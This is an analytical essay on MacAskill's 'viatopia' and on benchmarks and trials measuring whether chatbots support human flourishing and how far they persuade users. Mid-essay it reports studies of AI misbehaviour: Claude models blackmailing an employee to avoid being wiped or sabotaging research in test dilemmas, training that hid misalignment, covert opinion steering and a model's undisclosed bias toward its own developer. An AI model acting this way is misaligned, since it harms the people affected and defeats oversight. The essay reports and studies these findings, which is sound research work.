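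David Mathers, commenting on the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Judging by MacAskill's examples, the answer may be that some things help with almost any goal. This is convincing for wealth and knowledge but less so for other things, because the argument from history also applies to lists of useful conditions. A European asked in 1600 what every society needs might have put a single shared religion near the top of the list.

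Another commenter, Simon, wanted an example in which viatopianism and protopianism recommend different actions, since reformers also want peace, safety and wealth. Space law provides one. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggested that new space laws include a clause making any claim to resources outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. The lack of such a clause harms nobody today, so a reformer who worked through problems in order of urgency would probably never reach it.

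### What "on track" means

In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning an outcome better than 99.99% of the ways things could go from here. Expected value is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing qualifies, because its expected value is 54 and the threshold is 50.

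But a society with a 50% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 50% chance of extinction also qualifies, with a score of exactly 50. That is hard to reconcile with "very low levels of catastrophic risk", which MacAskill lists among the things a viatopia might have. For people who don't believe that outcomes can be measured on a scale like this, he offers a different version, which requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This version fits his list better because it excludes the society with a 50% chance of extinction.

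Both versions use the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. No such observer is available, so people would have to judge a society by the conditions on the list.

### Ten conditions and how to measure them

The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought and material wealth. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, and names five. He adds five conditions that would help a society steer towards good futures and away from terrible ones. He gives no indicators for any of them, so the indicators below are only suggestions.

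| Condition | Kind | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | Primary good | Income of the poorest tenth of people |
| Scientific knowledge and technology | Primary good | Share of an agreed list of open problems that researchers have solved |
| Ability to avoid war and other destructive competition | Primary good | Deaths in war |
| Ability to gain from trade | Primary good | Cost of making and enforcing a contract |
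| Very low catastrophic risk | Primary good | Forecasts of specified disasters |
| Options stay open | Steering | Share of major new laws that expire unless legislators renew them |
| People can and want to reflect on their values | Steering | Share of people who can explain a moral view they reject |
| Better arguments win over time | Steering | Whether debate makes forecasts more accurate |
| Decisions help people realise what they value | Steering | Share of people who still endorse a decision five years later |
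| These structures are hard to overturn | Steering | Number of independent bodies that must agree to a change |

A usable indicator of catastrophic risk more or less exists. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and AI systems. A government could publish three such figures every year for the risk of a disaster that kills at least ten million people. If all three rose, officials would find it hard to blame one group's pessimism. However, the three kinds of forecaster may share the same blind spots, and their forecasts can't cover specific dangers that nobody has thought of. "Very low" risk also needs to be defined by a number and a period, because a risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over ten years but 39% over five hundred.

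Optionality can be partly measured. MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless someone reauthorises them, perhaps after 20 years, and anyone could count how many new laws on AI and space have such a clause. The count would not show whether parliaments renew laws out of habit. It would also miss irreversible changes that no parliament votes on, such as the public forgetting how to manage without AI advisers. A term fixed in years may also be too long. If AI made everything change ten times as fast, a 20-year law would govern two centuries' worth of change at today's pace, so MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

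He also suggests limits on the use of space that take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Economists could check this trigger, but it might leave little time. If the space economy doubled every year and Earth's didn't grow, it would go from 1% of the size of Earth's to more than 100% in seven years.

Reflection on values is harder to measure. Researchers could ask people to explain a moral view they reject, then see whether its supporters accept the explanation as their own. This would test ability but not motivation, and someone could pass by repeating what an AI system had written for them. Counting how many people change their minds would be worse, because successful propaganda would also raise the count. In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill hopes that AI systems could help their users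 reflect, and points out that a handful of companies decide how these systems behave. A good indicator would therefore have to distinguish people whom AI has helped to think from people whom it has steered, and there is no established way to do that.

There is no usable indicator of whether better arguments win, because people disagree about which arguments are better. A partial substitute for questions of fact is to have a panel make forecasts, debate them and make new ones, then check a year later whether the debate brought the forecasts closer to the truth. But a panel that predicts inflation well might still be bad at deciding what rights digital minds should have. MacAskill needs good deliberation most for questions like the one about rights, which events never settle.

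### When two conditions conflict

Faster AI development could bring abundance sooner and also raise the risk of catastrophe. MacAskill uses this choice to show that piecemeal reform is not enough, but his list of conditions includes both abundance and low risk, and he gives neither a weight. His formal definition does provide a rule, which is to prefer the course that leaves society with the higher expected value. Suppose a faster course ends poverty ten years earlier but lowers the chance of a near-best future from 60% to 58%. If the future is long enough, those two percentage points could outweigh everything else. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within two points, though, and people who are poor now might reject the rule.

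Tristan Katz, another commenter, thinks the priority is obviously to delay superintelligence until people can make it safe. He worries that talk of a positive vision will give readers the wrong idea, as an essay on the bright future of nuclear power might have done before the bomb. MacAskill is closer to this view than the January essay suggests. In 2025 he listed slowing the intelligence explosion as a way to keep options open, for example through international limits on how many chips or power stations countries build each year. He admitted that each country would be tempted to cheat, but thought few political leaders would welcome an economy that doubled every six months, since they might not stay in charge of it.

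Keeping risk low can also conflict with spreading power widely. If ten separate projects each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 18%, compared with 2% for a single project. MacAskill told Wiblin that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrated power for this kind of reason, but that he doesn't. He thinks any one ruler probably has mistaken values and, without equals to argue with, is less likely to correct them. He also thinks people who gain total power tend to be worse than average, citing Stalin, Hitler and Mao.

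MacAskill has nevertheless explored how a coalition, mainly of democracies, could build superintelligence together. He admits to "a huge tension" here, because such a project could lead to a power grab, but he argues that the likely alternative is a project run by the United States alone. If each of five democracies had a 20% chance of turning authoritarian, and these chances were independent, the chance of all five doing so would be about 1 in 3,000. The chances are not independent, however, because an AI system that allowed one president to manage without workers and soldiers would offer the same temptation to the other four leaders.

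Mathers noticed that the January list omits the distribution of power. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes a broader accusation, that longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a central moral priority) generally portrays concentrated wealth and power as essential for steering civilisation. This fits some of the people MacAskill described to Wiblin but not MacAskill himself. He could answer the accusation more clearly by adding the distribution of power to the list.

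### Can a society keep its options open without closing some?

A society may need nearly permanent rules to stop anyone from seizing permanent control. MacAskill's list has this problem because he wants a wide range of futures to stay possible and the structures that protect them to be hard to overturn. For example, a ban on settling space would need someone strong enough to enforce it, who might be difficult to remove later.

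MacAskill replies with the example of the US Constitutional Convention, which he thinks locked in a process for experimenting rather than a particular outcome. This is only partly true. People who design a process usually protect some of the outcomes they want, and the convention did too. Until 1808, the Constitution barred any amendment banning the import of slaves, and it still prevents a state from losing its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

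Explicitly temporary agreements are a better answer. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Negotiations for definitive agreements started after five years, and the new agreements came into force four years later. According to MacAskill, countries outside the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. But a temporary agreement keeps options open only if every party is still strong enough to renegotiate when it ends, which is uncertain if one of them has built superintelligence by then.

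### Who decides when the thinking is over?

Before he wrote about viatopia, MacAskill joined the philosopher Toby Ord in promoting the "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from calamity, then debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia. He thinks it may not need to be long, because superintelligent systems could do a great deal of thinking in a short time. Another possible form is the "liberal pluralism" of the forum survey, a world of many communities that people are free to leave.

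That makes it more important to know who declares the debate finished, and MacAskill doesn't say who would. Over several centuries, people could at least follow the debate and object to its direction. If AI systems did the same work in a month, most people would have to accept or reject a conclusion they had no time to understand.

Wei Dai, who also commented on the essay, doubts that most people have the ability or philosophical training to reflect well on their values, and expects AI to make this worse or not much better. Dai thinks a solution needs at least a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed going without a final answer, so that society would be a viatopia "all the way down" and nobody would have to declare the debate over. But some choices can't stay provisional. Leaving most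 of the universe's resources unused during the debate is also a choice, and some of them will move out of reach in the meantime.

### Would well-regulated markets do the same job?

Simon suggests that markets might be the best route to viatopia, because they let a good future emerge without anyone designing it. Governments would prevent any one superintelligence from dominating and would tax activities that harm other people. The hard part would be making competition law and taxes strong enough to survive superintelligence, but Simon thinks this problem is at least well defined.

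Ord replied that Simon had claimed more than economic theory supports. Under ideal conditions, markets reach a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. If two people share ten loaves, five each is such a point, but so is ten for one and none for the other. Under a second theorem, markets can reach the fairer result if a government first redistributes wealth, but Ord pointed out that the fairness may then come mostly from the redistribution. Simon agreed that redistribution was important, but still thought it sensible to begin with existing institutions.

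Simon's proposal is easier to check than MacAskill's, since competition agencies already measure market shares and tax offices already measure income. But somebody still has to decide how much to redistribute and to whom. Markets respond to what people want now and can pay for, so future generations count only through people alive today who care about them. Markets also do nothing in particular to improve what people want.

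### Does viatopia rule anything out?

Viatopia is a vision that almost everyone can support, so it may not help in choosing between opposing policies. A government that races to build superintelligence could say it is heading for viatopia because it expects abundance, and a government that bans superintelligence could say the same because it is keeping risk low.

Viatopia excludes some policies. A government that accepted it could not let one company claim the asteroids for ever, or train a military AI system to be personally loyal to the president. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that people can influence the long-term future by shaping how values, institutions and power become locked in, as well as by preventing extinction. The idea therefore offers guidance about which decisions to leave reversible, but much less about how fast to develop AI.

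MacAskill called his list provisional and promised later essays on what viatopia might look like in practice. Much of the later work covers separate parts of the problem. His publication list at Forethought, *William MacAskill*, includes a series from late January on an international project to build AGI and a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, then essays in March on the character of AI systems. His colleagues published sketches of tools for coordination in April. In the interview with Wiblin, he described viatopia partly through questions about how widely to distribute power, who should hold it, when to make the major decisions and by what process. In October he discussed the subject again in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast with his colleague Mia Taylor about how donors could help put the world on track for a better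 future.

### The five questions

Viatopia is a state in which society is on track for a near-best future. Nobody can observe this directly, but observers could agree on whether some of the ten conditions are met, especially those about wealth, war and expiry clauses in laws.

Viatopia is a milestone on the way to a better future, but MacAskill gives it no date and names no smaller milestones leading up to it. The January essay doesn't describe a path to it. The 2025 essay lists dozens of possible steps, but MacAskill warned that they were not "deeply vetted" and that some might do harm.

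He doesn't say what would disqualify a society from being a viatopia. He doesn't specify how many of the ten conditions it must meet, or how well, so it could go on calling itself a viatopia while its options closed one by one.

The essay mostly uses "we" for those who must act. One newsletter reader objected that this "we" has never agreed on anything important, and another asked how AI companies and the people they may replace would reach agreement before the changes became irreversible. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) had already tried to map the groups whose support viatopia would need. MacAskill comes closest to naming who should act in his proposals for space. He singles out the United States as a country that could set a precedent by changing its own law, which is currently very permissive about private companies extracting resources in space.

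## Human flourishing as a measure of AI models

MacAskill's conditions apply to whole societies. Other researchers want to build a positive aim into AI systems themselves, so that a chatbot avoids harm and also helps people live well. This aim is easier to test than a vision of 2045 because anyone can question a model today. But it is much harder to tell from a model's answers whether its users' lives are getting better.

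### Preventing harm and supporting flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) compares alignment research to 20th-century psychology. Psychologists had become good at diagnosing and treating illness, but a person can be free of depression and still not have a good life, so some began to study purpose, friendship and personal strengths. The group, which includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks alignment needs a similar addition. Most current work is "negative", meaning it stops models from helping to build weapons, leaking private data or escaping human control. A positively aligned system would stay safe and actively support flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships.

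Suppose a student asks a chatbot to write an essay due tomorrow. Writing it breaks no safety rule, but the student learns nothing. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers, and Laukkonen and colleagues point out that people may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding. A model can therefore become more popular while doing its users less good.

They illustrate the difference between the two approaches with a ball rolling over a landscape, where the ball's position represents how the system behaves. The valleys are attractors, patterns of behaviour that the system tends to fall into and stay in. On one side are bad valleys such as flattery, manipulation and invented facts. Safety rules are like hills that push the ball away from these valleys but not towards anywhere in particular, so it can stop anywhere on a wide plain of behaviour that is merely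 "not-unsafe". Positive alignment would add good valleys on the far side. A system that had settled in one of them might avoid flattery without needing a rule against it.

This is a hypothesis, since nobody has mapped such a landscape. Some good and bad valleys may also lie close together, as warm encouragement and flattery do. Researchers could test the idea by training one model only on prohibitions and another on positive aims, then comparing their behavior in situations absent from both models' training.

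### The research agenda

Laukkonen and colleagues propose changes at every stage of building a model. Developers would begin by writing tests for the qualities they want. When choosing training text, they would remove toxic material and add examples of care and good moral reasoning from many cultures. Later, they would reward honesty and kindness separately, so that a gain in one could not hide a loss in the other. They would also train on conversations that last for months and give models a memory of each user's long-term goals. When agents work together, developers would reward cooperation as well as finished tasks.

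Most of these are directions for research, without dates or failure conditions. Researchers can already measure some of a model's moral reasoning. One test, MoReBench, uses experts' checklists to grade how a model reasons about a dilemma rather than whether it reaches one approved verdict. The effect on users is much harder to measure. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest looking for early signs, such as whether people feel more capable and independent, or can later do alone what the system helped them do. A school could test this by having students solve ten problems with a chatbot and ten similar ones without it a week later. If the chatbot had only supplied answers, the students would do much worse on the second set.

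### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark, or standard test, for Gloo, a technology company whose audience includes churches. It covers character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first six dimensions come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. VanderWeele regards religious community as a path to flourishing rather than one of its main components, but the benchmark adds faith as a seventh dimension.

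The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests of subjects such as medicine and philosophy. The rest ask for advice, for example on how to tell whether you are isolating yourself too much. AI models acting as expert judges grade the advice with 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person could act on it. An answer about retirement savings that mentions talking to family can also receive a grade for relationships.

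The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores, which is the seventh root of their product. When the scores are uneven, this gives a lower result than an ordinary average would. For example, two scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30.

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 72, with 88 for finances and 43 for faith. Without faith, it would have scored 78. With faith at 43, even perfect scores on the other six dimensions would have raised it only to 89, below the benchmark's target of 90. So whether a model can reach the target depends heavily on how the benchmark treats faith. Hilliard and colleagues call the target "somewhat arbitrary". It has no deadline, and nobody has promised to act if models miss it.

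The grades for advice are also hard to trust. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, answered 23% of the health questions correctly, about the same as guessing, while o3 answered 78%. Yet the judges gave the small model's health advice 88 and o3's 92. The advice questions were different, so the small model's advice may have been sound, but the judges may also have rewarded answers for seeming caring and practical. The designers had not yet compared the judges' grades with those of human experts.

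Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) gives June results for 36 models. Four OpenAI models led with scores of 83 or 84. Between December and June, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the character questions with correct answers fell from 83% to 37%, although Gloo kept the same set-up. These questions present two short scenarios and ask which of them involve clear wrongdoing. The drop raises doubts about the test, because a change in how the model handled this format is more likely than a collapse in its character within six months.

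Another OpenAI model, GPT OSS 120B, went from zero to the 70s or 80s on several questions about faith. OpenAI has published this model, so Gloo presumably tested the same one both times. The change therefore probably came from chance, how a provider ran the model or the judges. The judges are OpenAI models too, and Gloo cannot control how they change. Hilliard and colleagues note that research is mixed on whether AI judges favour models from their own family.

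### Testing whole conversations

A single answer cannot show how a model behaves when a user persists. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in conversations of up to six exchanges. One AI model played the user, a teenager or an adult with a problem, and another judged the result using criteria from 26 benchmarks, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark.

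| | Flourishing AI Benchmark | ImpactBench |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,229 questions | 809 criteria, 48,540 conversations |
| Grader | AI judges playing experts, plus answer keys | One AI judge, with experts checking a sample |
| How scores are combined | Geometric mean of seven dimensions | Share of conversations passed, with separate scores for showing good behaviour and avoiding harmful behaviour |
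| Top scores in 2026 | 84 out of 100 | 75% for good behaviour, 68% for avoiding harm |

On average, models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of conversations. In one learning conversation, a simulated student under deadline pressure asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but when pressed it did the student's thinking, writing the whole essay and calling it "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations.

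These failure rates do not apply to everyday use, because the simulated users pressed the models to misbehave. The test format may also explain part of the gap between the two averages. A model can fail a whole conversation because of one lapse, as GPT-5.6 Terra did when it told a user to turn down a job offer but gave balanced advice before and after. If a model had an independent 10% chance of a lapse in each of six replies, it would complete only 53% of conversations without one. By contrast, a model may need only one good reply to pass a test for good behaviour.

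The AI judge agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But on four criteria that several experts graded, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, and they agreed least about whether a model was helping someone to learn step by step. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models and came second, so the grading would be worth repeating with a judge from another company.

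### From good answers to better lives

A high score shows that a model can give advice that a judge approves of. Real users may ignore the advice, or the model may behave differently if it can tell that a user is simulated. Suppose a lonely man asks how to make friends and the model suggests joining a choir. A judge gives the answer full marks, but the man enjoys the conversation so much that he talks to the model every evening and never joins the choir. He could become lonelier even if every answer were excellent. Both Hilliard and colleagues and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that their scores don't measure what happens to users.

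Trials that follow users are still scarce. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) finds relatively little research on whether chatbots cause better or worse mental health. It describes one randomised trial that compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but every group used one, so the trial could not show whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In a six-week randomised trial, American college students used an app called Flourish, which combines a chatbot with exercises from research on well-being. Students with the app reported more positive feelings and less loneliness than the control group. But the designers built the app to improve well-being, so the result may not apply to general chatbots.

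*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. Those patients were less satisfied, found it harder to communicate with their doctors and were less inclined to follow medical advice. This could harm their health, or improve it if they were right to question a treatment, and the study does not estimate the net effect. Satisfaction alone would therefore be a poor measure of whether the chatbot helped.

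*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower well-being, and reduced contact with other people appeared to explain part of the link. However, people who were already getting lonelier may have turned to AI for company. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and the statistical correction for this depends on assumptions about who dropped out.

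None of these studies tested whether a model with a higher flourishing score benefits its users more. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a high- or low-scoring model and comparing how their lives are going months later. *Position* (2026) recommends following up with willing users days or weeks after a conversation, and using established questionnaires on life satisfaction. Following up need not be difficult. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, the chatbot sent people a link to a mood questionnaire every week.

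### Goodhart's law

Flourishing scores are open to Goodhart's law, which says that once a measure becomes a target, people find ways to raise it without improving what it stands for. A developer who trained a model on the Flourishing AI Benchmark might teach it to end every answer with a practical step and a suggestion to talk to family. The judges could then mark more criteria as met even if users were no better off.

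*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's safety training. The company had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system learns that an employee who is about to wipe it is having an affair, and could blackmail him. In others, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of these tests, so the researchers tried several kinds of further training.

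| Training material | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model also gives ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the material with reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | About the same, with far less material |

The last two methods look equally good on these tests alone. The researchers also ran a separate automated audit for a wider range of bad behaviour. The model trained on advice did best in this audit, while training on cases like the tests did not improve the results. The advice material was only 3 million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 85 million for the larger set of test-like dilemmas.

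The difference also appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained that way. A company that looked only at the blackmail test would have missed this misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

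Reasons and principles seem to carry over better. To produce the advice material, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though they were not written to target blackmail.

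This is some evidence for the idea of positive attractors, since teaching a model good character reduced harms that the lessons didn't cover. But the researchers measured misbehaviour, not flourishing. They don't fully understand why the methods work, and they tested the methods mostly on small and medium-sized models from one company. They also can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

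Developers should keep a held-out measure, meaning one they don't train on. They also have to be careful about using it to choose between training methods. Suppose a company tries 20 equally good methods and picks the one with the best audit score. If each score has a random error of about 3 points, the winner will look nearly 6 points better than it is, on average. To estimate the winner's score without this bias, the company needs another test that it hasn't used yet.

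ImpactBench has this problem because its criteria and transcripts are public. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could use its results in training, which would help correct real failures but make later scores less informative. Outsiders could keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly. Follow-up surveys of users would be harder to game, but a charming model might still persuade people to report being happy. Researchers should therefore also record things like how often users see their friends.

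### Whose idea of flourishing?

Even a good test of flourishing requires someone to decide what flourishing is. A second version of Gloo's benchmark applies the same seven dimensions from a Christian point of view. In June, all 36 models scored lower on it than on the original, Claude Opus 4.5 by 19 points and GPT-5 Mini by 4. Gloo faults the models for giving secular, neutral answers and avoiding explicit Christian claims. Many people who are not Christian would want those answers, and further testing would not show which side was right.

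The disagreement varies by subject. Models' average score for faith was 30 points lower on the Christian version, while their average for health was only 6 points lower. These score differences are only a rough guide to how much people disagree, but they suggest that people with different beliefs could share a test of health advice more easily than a test of spiritual advice.

Pluralists reply that a model doesn't need a single idea of the good life. Laukkonen and colleagues describe three ways to avoid one. A model could set out all the reasonable answers to a disputed question, answer from a perspective the user has chosen, or give different answers about as often as people in a population do. If a woman asked whether to give up her job to care for her father, the model might explain several views of family duty, or answer as a Confucian if she had requested that. Somebody still has to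 decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives to allow and which population to copy. Standard alignment training may make pluralism harder, because one study that Laukkonen and colleagues cite found that it narrowed the range of models' answers.

Another reply is to let users decide. A woman might tell her chatbot to help her learn French and not to translate for her. If she later asks for a translation, it reminds her of the plan and lets her change her mind. The chatbot is holding her to a goal she set, rather than one a company chose for her. Laukkonen and colleagues also imagine a market in which charities and other groups sell sets of values for AI models, such as a package for parents who homeschool.

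User choice has limits too. People who enjoy flattery may choose a flattering chatbot, and a child has little say over a package that a parent buys. Communities could make some of the decisions. In an experiment with Anthropic, about 1,000 people helped write principles for a model, which then showed less bias without performing worse on other tests. The experiment shows that public involvement is feasible, but not that it helps anyone flourish. Democracies set school curricula and public health goals, which people can debate and vote to change, so Laukkonen and colleagues go too far when they write that any central definition of the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism".

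### Why helping each user isn't enough

Even a model that served every user well might not lead to a good future. Companies train AI systems mostly to do what users ask, because customers pay for this and people can easily judge whether a poem or a computer program is good. It is much harder to judge whether an answer has made society fairer.

Suppose 100 people are looking for work and AI lets each of them send ten times as many applications. Every user gets the help they asked for, but employers have ten times as much to read and the number of jobs stays the same. Other requests help the user at someone else's expense. Laukkonen and colleagues note that a model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb but help make a factory farm more efficient, despite the ethical questions about how such farms treat animals. An obedient model could also help a company weaken pollution laws.

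The same systems could also help people solve shared problems, by designing cleaner factories or drafting better treaties, but only if someone asks them to and pays for the work. People who suffer from a problem may have no money to spend on it, and animals and future generations cannot ask.

Flourishing benchmarks don't close this gap, because they grade a model's conversations with one person at a time. The Flourishing AI Benchmark leaves out job losses, environmental damage and effects on other countries. A model that puts people out of work could therefore still get full marks for giving them kind, practical advice.

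## From a vague aspiration to a measurable target: a worked example

People who design flourishing benchmarks start from a model's answers and hope that good answers lead to good lives. A planner can instead start from what should be true of people and ask what an AI system would have to do to make it likely. The table illustrates this approach with a target for the aspiration "AI helps people think for themselves". Nobody has adopted this target, and another planner could reasonably choose different thresholds and dates.

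| Step | In the example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Social outcome | In 2030, adults can weigh claims about public questions without AI at least as well as in 2027 | Thinking for yourself is mainly a skill of weighing evidence |
| 2. What must be true | Chatbots do not quietly steer people's opinions | Steering is an important threat to that skill |
| 3. Property of the AI system | The chatbot does not argue for one side of a political question unless the user asks it to | Graders can agree on what counts as arguing for a side |
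| 4. Measure | Graders read test conversations, and a randomised trial measures shifts in users' opinions | The model behaves the same way in tests as in real use |
| 5. Threshold | No steering in 3,000 conversations, and an opinion shift that is clearly below 3 points out of 100 | Smaller shifts do little harm |
| 6. Failure condition | The model misses either threshold, then misses it again in a fresh test | Two misses are unlikely to be bad luck |
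| 7. Owner and review date | The head of the communications regulator suspends a failing model; first review on 30 June 2028, then every six months | The regulator has the legal power and the staff |

### Three choices before any measurement

"Thinking for yourself" could also mean forming opinions without outside influence. By that definition, a woman who changes her mind about a new railway after a chatbot shows her a cost estimate isn't thinking for herself. By the definition used in this example, she is, as long as she can judge whether the estimate is any good. People who define it as freedom from outside influence need a different target, because no result further down the table will satisfy them.

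The second row leaves out much of what people need to weigh claims well, including schools that teach them how, reliable news, and practice. The example focuses on steering because the company that runs a chatbot has direct control over steering, and because there is a precedent. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

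The third row restates the social condition as something a grader can look for in a text. A user who asks for the best case for a wealth tax should get one, so only unrequested argument counts. But a grader who reads one conversation at a time can miss a slant. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was its own developer, Anthropic, than when it was OpenAI, and it mostly did not disclose this influence. No single forecast was obviously wrong, and the bias appeared only when the researchers compared many answers to the two versions of the question. Testers should therefore include pairs of questions with the names of parties or companies swapped.

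### How far chatbots move opinions

To choose a threshold, a planner needs to know how much chatbots change people's minds, and two sets of experiments give very different answers.

To study quiet steering in ordinary use, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and recruited American registered voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). It was to do so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The rest used the chatbot without the instruction, but 632 of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

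Eight weeks of steering moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

Steering had little effect partly because it was rare. After five weeks, only a third of the steered group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested topics about money. Even then, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the steered group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people whose habits led to more than twice as many persuasive conversations were no more persuaded. The steered group also seems to have noticed a difference, since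 they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well AI can persuade people once they are in a conversation. Their four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policies by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. They rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

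In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions about 14 points further than the control conversation. Champion debaters moved them about 6 points less than AI, even though they had chosen their issues and researched them in advance. In the third, professional canvassers moved opinions about 7 points, again roughly 6 fewer than AI. In the fourth, each participant could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for a canvasser who had worked for a firm that used to raise funds for the charity.

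AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The effect fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

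One conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot can therefore change a person's mind, at least for a while, but few people have such conversations. This complicates the worked example, because its second row treats quiet steering as an important threat and the best experiment on ordinary use found a very small effect. A planner could focus on open persuasion instead, which changes people's views much more, but people can recognise it and walk away. Velez and colleagues also used a restrained instruction on a single issue, whereas a company could train a model to steer people on many. They point out that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. The second row is worth keeping, but it covers only part of the danger.

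Regulators would have to test each model separately. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. It measured how well a model persuades when told to, not how often it tries to persuade people who haven't asked.

### How many people the trial needs

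In the example trial, half the participants use the chatbot as the company sells it, and half use a version that declines to discuss one policy, such as rent control. After eight weeks, everyone rates the policy from 0 to 100. The policy has to be one on which well-informed people disagree, because otherwise the chatbot could fail the test by giving accurate information.

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

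n = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.842)² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's ratings vary, and Δ is the smallest shift the trial should be able to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a trial of a harmless chatbot raises a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the trial detects a real shift of size Δ four times in five. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 3-point shift takes about 1,090 people in each group, and detecting a 1-point shift takes nine times as many, about 9,800.

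The standard deviation is a guess. Velez and colleagues' results imply one of about 1.4 points on their five-point scale, or roughly 35 out of 100, which would double both numbers. However, they used each person's earlier answers in their analysis, and without those they would have needed four or five times as many people for the same precision.

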